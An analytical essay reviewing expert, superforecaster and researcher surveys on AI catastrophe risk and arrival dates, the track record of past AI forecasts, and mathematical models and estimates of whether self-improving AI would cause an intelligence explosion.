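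Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts to a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In LEAP, the median superforecaster put the chance at 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Some panellists expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Their low figure for catastrophe therefore depends partly on people reacting well to warnings.

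### People who work on the risks

The highest estimate comes from a February 2026 survey of people attending that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who were willing to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

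*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

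This is far higher than the 0.3% that LEAP's experts gave for 2030, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a summary of the study, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses. A severe cyberattack could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone, whereas LEAP's catastrophe would kill more than 800 million people. The study's experts also assumed business as usual, with no special effort to reduce the risks.

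| Group | Answers from | Question | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (Müller and Bostrom) | 2012–13 | Year with a 50% chance of machines that can do most jobs | Open | 2040 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Open | 2061, 2059, 2047, 2042 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2024 | Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | Open | 2098 |
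| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | 2023, 2024 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 5%, then 10%; mean 16.2%, then 18.3% |
| AI specialists (tournament) | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | Median 12% |
| Superforecasters (tournament) | 2022 | Same | By 2100 | Median 2.13% |
| Experts (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | Median 5% |
| Superforecasters (LEAP) | May–June 2026 | Same | By 2100 | Median 2.4% |
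| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | Median 25%; mean 34% |
| AI risk experts (Delphi) | 2025 | One kind of AI risk kills over a million people or costs over $100 billion | Five years | 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds |

The risk questions in the table overlap, but none of them includes all the others. A war started by AI that killed a billion people would count as a catastrophe in LEAP's question but not in AI Impacts', because humanity would survive and might recover. If machines took permanent control but left everyone alive, only AI Impacts' question would count it. AI Impacts' general question also has no deadline, so respondents could include disasters in the twenty-second century.

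### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts provides the clearest example of a wording effect. In the same round that put HLMI at 2042, it also asked when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The 50% date for that was 2098, 56 years later. Yet occupations are made up of tasks, so on a strict reading of the definitions, machines that were better and cheaper at every task should also be able to do every job, and full automation should come no later than HLMI.

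The group's researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though they think differences in definition and wording explain part of it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people picture a particular job, such as nurse or priest, and think of obstacles that "task" doesn't bring to mind. A journalist could report either 2042 or 2098 from the same survey. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the earlier date was reported far more widely for the 2023 round.

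Experts' forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability, and the other half for the probability of the milestone by a given year. In 2023, respondents asked when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of only 30%, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years. AI Impacts assigned respondents to the two groups at random, so the difference must come almost entirely from the question.

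Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations. He recommends replacing the single date with a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. The range gives a much better idea of how uncertain the researchers were.

Answers to the extinction question also depended on its wording. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and asked others how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. But its median estimate was higher, at 10%, which Grace (2022) called weird. Naming a cause may have raised estimates by making the disaster easier to imagine, and respondents' preference for round numbers could also have widened the gap.

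Organisers can misread their own questions too. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's 2025 launch announcement, originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. LEAP had in fact asked what share of its panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description, and the institute corrected the text after a reader pointed this out. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of panellists to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

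Portfolio reports that in a different survey, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median risk estimate of 10%, since someone who takes that risk seriously can still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

### Who counts as an expert, and who replies

None of these groups is expert in everything the question requires. People who publish at AI conferences know how to build the systems, but most haven't studied where the technology might lead. In AI Impacts's 2023 survey, only about 10% of respondents had taken a particular interest in the social effects of machines more intelligent than people. Superforecasters have proved their skill on questions settled within a few years, but nobody has a track record on questions about 2100. The people at the safety summit have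 probably thought about the problem most, but many of them chose their careers because they were already worried, so their 25% reflects that worry as well as their knowledge.

Surveying conference authors can also bias the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who know the most about unreleased models, are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list.

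Critics of the AI Impacts surveys have focused on the people who didn't reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and about 10% in the latest round. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, and that these researchers may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

Grace replied to this kind of objection at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so recipients can't easily tell that the survey covers extinction. AI Impacts pays respondents, which attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject. About 95% of those who answered a first question in 2023 reached the end, so very few people can have quit because they objected to the questions on extinction.

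Her strongest evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or very little about machines more intelligent than people. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to raise the alarm, and their median was also 5%. One known bias would have lowered the survey's estimates, because people who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

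These checks make it unlikely that a small group of worried researchers produced the 5%. They are less good at ruling out the opposite possibility, that people who find the whole topic silly ignore any email about the future of AI. Grace knows of a few researchers who avoided the survey because of their opinions, but thinks they are too few to matter much. Still, nine out of ten people didn't reply, and checks on those who did can't establish what the rest think.

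The Delphi study's recruitment probably favoured people who are concerned about AI. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or an organisation working on AI safety or governance, or at least three substantial research contributions on such subjects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 20% of the 826 people approached through trackable channels completed the study. People who think AI risks are exaggerated are less likely to work on them, and perhaps less likely to complete a long questionnaire about 24 of them.

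### What a median hides

After the 2023 round, headlines said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described these headlines as variations on one theme. They left out disempowerment, which people might survive, and made the researchers sound as if they agreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 individual answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 70%.

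The December 2024 answers still varied widely. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That goes a bit too far, since three-quarters of respondents gave at least 1%, which would be an alarming risk for any other technology. But quoting the median as the view of "the experts" implies a consensus that doesn't exist. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament varied even more. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of forecasts for extinction by 2100 ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

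Researchers can be just as divided about dates. Adamczewski found that one large cluster of researchers put the probability of full automation of occupations by 2080 or 2100 near 0%, while another put it near 100%. The median of such answers could easily be a probability that almost nobody believes.

Using the mean doesn't solve this, because the mean depends heavily on the highest estimates and barely reflects differences between very small ones. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance and another gives 1%, for a mean of 5.5%. If the second expert's estimate drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean falls only to 5.05%. An alternative is to convert the two probabilities to odds, multiply them together, take the square root and convert the result back to a probability. This gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. This method is more sensitive to very small estimates, which is right if the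 expert had good grounds for 0.1% but wrong if the expert just meant "very unlikely".

Some people have started to ask AI systems instead. Kauk put AI Impacts's question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard of similar machine forecasts in September. The answers from Kauk's models vary far less than researchers' answers do, but they are not independent, because the models were trained on much the same text, probably including the published surveys. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

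### Whether the numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, which they reposted in October 2026, they argue that putting a number on a vague fear makes it look like the product of a tested method. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a median expert estimate of 10% doesn't include the reasons behind it.

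Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable but still thinks they are useful. People used to make the reassuring claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The surveys refuted it, even if every individual estimate was a guess. She adds that governments have to guess anyway, because a decision to speed up or regulate a technology assumes something about the size of the risk.

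Both arguments seem sound within limits. That thousands of researchers take a danger seriously is a good reason to investigate it, and would be equally good if their median estimate were 4% or 12%. A policy that made sense at 10% but not at 5% would need much better evidence than a survey can supply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP, whose questions are mostly about nearer and more measurable events.

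## When: forecasts of superhuman AI and how earlier ones fared

Since the 1950s, people have forecast that machines will reach a stated level by a stated year. Anyone can score these forecasts, unlike a forecast that AI will kill everyone. The date also matters to every plan for dealing with AI. If superhuman AI is forty years away, researchers may have time to work out how to control it, and governments to argue about rules. If it comes in 2027, people will mostly have to rely on the methods and laws they already have.

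### The dates that have passed

None of Good's forecasts came true by the dates he gave. In a history of AI forecasts written for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) records that Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. His best-known forecast, for the twentieth century, is the easiest to excuse, because he called the event only "more probable than not", and forecasts made with that much confidence should be wrong fairly often. The ranges are harder to excuse because they were far too narrow.

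Vinge gave a wider range, from 2005 to 2030, which has not yet ended. He stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk (Vinge, 2010). But he had also written in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. No system yet matches his 2010 description of creatures that surpass people "in every intellectual and creative dimension", although AI can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

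Sceptics more often cite forecasts by the founders of AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Both men were wrong, but Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that people exaggerate some of the most famous examples. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do", but added that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in some manual work, face-to-face services and certain kinds of problem-solving. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his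 denial is believable because the journalist made other mistakes, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

The field as a whole was never that confident. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. The last group, which was the largest, hasn't been proved wrong. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs.

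In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. People most often predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years.

This record is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is weak evidence that superhuman AI is still far off. Every forecast of a date before its actual arrival will fail, so we would expect a long run of failures even if it were about to arrive. Simon and Minsky were also judging from early programs that worked very differently from today's trained networks. But their mistake suggests that people impressed by a new method tend to overlook the work that remains, and this could be happening again.

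### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake and underestimated the pace of progress. Piper and a co-author found that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised researchers, superforecasters and most other people. But AI researchers' 2016 forecasts of 32 milestones looked about right overall when compared with events after ChatGPT appeared, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*.

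The participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of the tournament's 172. Four were about AI's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and its performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of these four a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%.

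The same people were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and carbon dioxide capture from the air, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and neither did better as individuals than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

People who followed AI closely did much better on forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the predictions of 421 people, most of them recruited through a newsletter and social media. They were not a typical group, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best actual score was 40.7%. They overestimated the score on a software benchmark (88% predicted, 81% actual) and underestimated the score on a cybersecurity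 benchmark (62% predicted, 82% actual).

Their forecasts of revenue and public opinion were less accurate than their benchmark forecasts. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, scored predictions over a longer period, 18 months, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that anyone who assumed the leaders' six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

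Todd was too cautious himself. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected, but AI reached 94% by September. Almost everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

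He attributes part of his error to the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but people tend to expect 10% to be followed by 12%. He also wasn't confident that the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. He is right about mathematics and coding, but most of his examples come from those fields or from company revenue. Scores on mathematics and coding tests tend to rise together, so the underestimates are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. As Todd acknowledges, most forecasters correctly expected little effect on national output or employment by now.

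The *AI 2027* scenario has been among the most accurate forecasts, though progress has been slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, so a change they expected to take a year would take about 18 months. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. Todd, using a later update, puts it at 70–90%.

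None of this supports narrow forecast ranges. Carlini (2025), in *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. Optimists and sceptics were both overconfident. On a question about AI in programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that at most half could be right, whatever the answer.

### Where forecasts stand, and what they are forecasts of

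The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert saw an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does come by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and superforecasters in 2047.

Experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, but only on the assumption that it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% somewhat later than 2050, the year that would appear in a headline.

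The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

| Forecasters | Milestone | What has to be true | Forecast |
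|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Eight-hour software tasks | AI succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more | 2030 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI | AI on public sale beats nine out of ten professionals at 90% or more of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
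| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Definitions explain some of the gap between 2027 and 2050. A superhuman AI researcher needs to be good at only one kind of work, and its owner could keep it secret and spend heavily to run it. LEAP's AGI has to be good at law, accounting and every other desk job, and be on sale at a tolerable price. The panel's question adds the requirement that most panellists agree that AGI exists, and this form of question had already led to an error in *Introducing LEAP*.

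But the gap remains when the definitions are similar. The project's top-expert-dominating AI requires at least as much ability as LEAP's AGI, yet the project gives it a 35–65% chance within about a year, while LEAP's experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039. Public sale and cost could explain a delay of a few years, but hardly one of more than a decade. AI Impacts' respondents also gave an earlier date, 2042, for HLMI, a harder milestone. Most of the gap must come from different expectations about progress, especially about whether AI that can do AI research will quickly learn to do everything else.

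LEAP's forecast dates may also be outdated. LEAP asked its experts how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours. The experts also answered before that summer's cyberattacks and that autumn's mathematical proofs.

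The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to take over coding, although its members' median dates were later. At the end of 2025 it moved its forecast for superintelligence later, to 2034, The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, brought his date for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change in the group's dates in August. Three months later, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher fell from about 2030 to 2027.

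Changing a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, and the group publishes its mistakes. But the evidence for the November change was mainly one estimate by METR of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Under even the most aggressive version of the group's model, so large a speed-up had less than a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't yet know why the model failed. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, but most of these assume that a recent trend will continue. Forecasters went wrong in the 1960s by making that assumption, though it would have been correct in 2025.

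Zvi Mowshowitz thinks some people are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He advises making plans that would work if it came in 2027 and wouldn't fail if it came later. That seems wise, given how often forecast dates have moved.

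### Whether accuracy earns trust about catastrophe

Many of the people who predicted rapid AI progress also warn of disaster. Dylan Matthews, a former journalist, thinks being right about progress earns their warnings a serious hearing. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says he made a bad mistake in 2015 when he wrote an article dismissing concern about AI as a distraction from global poverty. He notes that the forecasters Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came from the community he had criticised, were very accurate about 2025. He still doubts many of that community's predictions, such as economic growth of 30% a year, but no longer dismisses them outright. Although Matthews is admitting his own error, he also has some stake in the matter because he now works for a funder of AI safety research.

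Kokotajlo has an impressive record too. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years of AI, and Scott Alexander judges in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that he got nearly all of it right. Alexander is not a neutral judge, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. By his account, Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China, and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy, to come years later than they did. Kokotajlo also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. Like the people in Epoch AI's review, he was better at predicting what AI could do than how people would use it or respond to it.

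Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record of this kind can justify trusting someone's probability of extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the original 2024 version of their essay, they imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections announcing, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's skill with elections is no reason to believe the announcement.

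They add a mathematical argument that a good forecasting record can't rule out large overestimates of tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second will greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks, but on one standard scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

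That argument is much weaker against someone who gives 10%. If a forecaster gave each of fifty unrelated events a 10% chance, the chance that none would happen if the forecasts were accurate is about one in 200, so a habit of exaggerating risks to that extent would soon show. But a person could be well calibrated about everything else and still be wrong about AI, so the alien example is the better objection. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the October 2026 repost, says that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024.

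*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities at least make it possible to hold people to account by tracking who predicts AI progress well. This is true of progress. The 2022 tournament could partly test whether such tracking also helps with catastrophe, and the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks. The test was weak because few of the 38 questions were about AI and participants differed little in accuracy. *Is it so much to ask* cites a review by Muehlhauser that found too little data to tell whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

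The accuracy of progress forecasts can still matter indirectly to estimates of risk. LEAP's experts gave a much higher risk of catastrophe if AI advances rapidly than if it advances slowly, so anyone whose low estimate depended on slow progress has a reason to raise it after the past two years. Someone whose estimate is low because they think superintelligence would be easy to control has no such reason, and may have forecast the progress accurately.

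## Whether AI that improves AI would cause an explosion

Most people who expect superhuman AI by 2027 expect AI to speed up its own development. This feedback loop could keep accelerating, settle into steady growth or fade out, depending on how much each improvement speeds up the next. I. J. Good thought it would "unquestionably" keep accelerating.

### Good's loop as an equation

Let C stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all the research on its successors. A simple model of the loop is:

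dC/dt = kC^p

The left side is the speed at which capability grows. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the speed depends on current capability. If p is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential, like compound interest. If p is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, and C becomes infinite within a finite time, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

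Suppose C starts at 1 and k is 0.5 per year, so capability initially grows at a rate of 50% a year whatever the value of p. If p is 1.5, the solution is C = 16/(4 − t)^2, where t is the time in years. As t approaches four years, the denominator approaches zero and C grows without limit.

| Years | C if p = 0.5 | C if p = 1 | C if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
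| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | Infinite |

After one year the three curves are still close together, so early data might not show which one AI was following.

No real machine could follow the last curve to infinity, because there are limits to how much computing a chip can do and how much intelligence any program can get out of that computing. The machine would also have to go around the loop infinitely many times. Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time". If it never fell below, say, a week, capability could rise enormously but would still be finite on any given date. Some rounds currently take much longer than that, since a large training run can take three months or more.

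Ord thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would accelerate as machines replaced human researchers, become exponential and very fast once the rounds of improvement could get no shorter, and eventually level off. That could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the growth curve, people would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

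The value of p also depends on how people measure capability. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) addresses a related question, what it could mean for intelligence to explode. Chess programs' ratings, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line, but the rating scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a given player have risen exponentially. The same progress gives a p of 0 if capability is measured by ratings and 1 if it is measured by odds. Many recent models avoid the problem by letting C stand for efficiency in using computing power, so they describe a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

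### What sets the exponent

Economists who study innovation have a standard way to break p down, which Ord and others have applied to AI as p = 1 + λ − β. The term λ measures how much faster research goes when there are more researchers, and it is low if they duplicate each other's work. The term β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the field advances.

If a software improvement makes AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, but the next improvement will probably be harder to find. If λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty, so p is above 1 and progress accelerates.

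This leaves out the other things research needs. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company's chips could already run AI equivalent to at least two million top researchers, if expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's models. But these AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. The limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments can predict what will work at large scale, computing power may be much less of an obstacle. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to tell which of these is true.

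Human review could also limit how fast research goes. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if machines did the rest instantly. A company could remove this limit by dropping the review, but it would then know less about what its machines were building.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it got far ahead of the rest of the world. He expected a few deep insights into how minds work to matter a great deal. Hanson thought progress came from many small innovations, which companies buy, copy and build on, so no one project would get far ahead of everyone else combined.

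Hanson also thought growth could be fast, and had suggested in 1998 that machine intelligence might let the world economy double in somewhere between a month and a year. The two men disagreed more about whether the explosion would happen in one place. So far the industry looks more like Hanson's picture, with several companies releasing comparable models within months of each other. That could change if AI began to speed up one company's research much more than its rivals'.

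In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns, meaning how much intelligence an AI system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself. He described three cases, which roughly match the three ranges of p.

In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. In an "intelligence combustion", machines reinvest their gains about as successfully as people do, and growth stays exponential but gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed it. In an "intelligence explosion", the returns are much higher because a machine can give itself a larger or faster brain, which no human inventor has been able to do.

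For the last case, Yudkowsky drew on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so larger gains in intelligence apparently did not require exponentially more effort. This is some evidence against the fizzle, but he called the summary "incredibly oversimplified". Brains also evolved by trial and error, so the difficulty of improving them that way may be a poor guide to how hard it is for engineers to improve a neural network.

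Ord's comparison with the first nuclear reactor is more useful. In Chicago in December 1942, each generation of neutrons was on average 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. Without them, a reaction with the same growth factor would have doubled every tenth of a second. The time per round therefore mattered as much as the gain per round, and Ord makes the same point about AI. Enrico Fermi, the physicist who ran the experiment, could calculate both in advance, but nobody can yet do this for AI.

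### Chollet and Thorstad

The AI researcher François Chollet argued against the explosion in a well-known 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists discover more. Yet science has needed far more people and money just to keep progress roughly steady. He also argued that what a mind can achieve depends on its body, its tools and the civilisation around it, so a machine that rewrote only its own brain would soon run into other limits.

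Chollet is right that a self-improving system needn't explode. But the number of human scientists grows slowly, because people take decades to raise and train, whereas a software improvement could enlarge an artificial workforce within days. The history of science is therefore evidence of how hard ideas are to find, but not of what happens when each discovery also adds researchers.

David Thorstad makes the philosophical case against an explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence, and that its defenders have offered little. He also thinks improvement will slow because some part of the process will always lag behind and good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Keeping chip density doubling on schedule took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014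 as in 1971.

That example is weaker than it looks. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies chip density about three million times. If chips had supplied the research labour, and that labour had grown in proportion to their density, it would have grown far more than eighteenfold. The increasing difficulty of finding ideas would not have stopped the loop by itself. Thorstad's objection about bottlenecks is stronger than his objection about ideas, because better chips also required increasingly expensive factories, which extra researchers can't replace.

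Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains at tasks such as chess. This comparison again depends on the scale used, because chess ratings are logarithmic. His complaint about missing evidence was fair when Good and Chalmers were the main sources, but several groups have since tried to estimate the returns.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

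Researchers usually report the ratio of λ to β, which they call the returns to research effort. An explosion requires a ratio above 1, the same condition as a p above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from earlier estimates that the returns might be high enough for growth towards a mathematical singularity. It called the evidence inconclusive but recommended preparing for that outcome.

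Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who include Hinton, Bengio and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculated what this would mean once AI did all the research. The average estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes the ratio, p, about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality would then take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

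These figures are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas include ratios well below 1, at which progress would fade. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from computing power. But the true ratio could be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training.

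The estimate of λ is especially doubtful. A value of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but the standard theory assumes that researchers get in each other's way and that λ is at most 1. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, p would be 0.99 and there would be no explosion. This check is rough, because re-estimating one number would probably change the other. But it shows how much the conclusion depends on small differences in poorly measured quantities.

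A small change in the assumptions could also move the model's dates considerably, including the year-and-a-half figure. If the doublings kept shortening at the same rate, the model would reach infinity after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold speed-up. Any minimum length for a training run would delay both dates.

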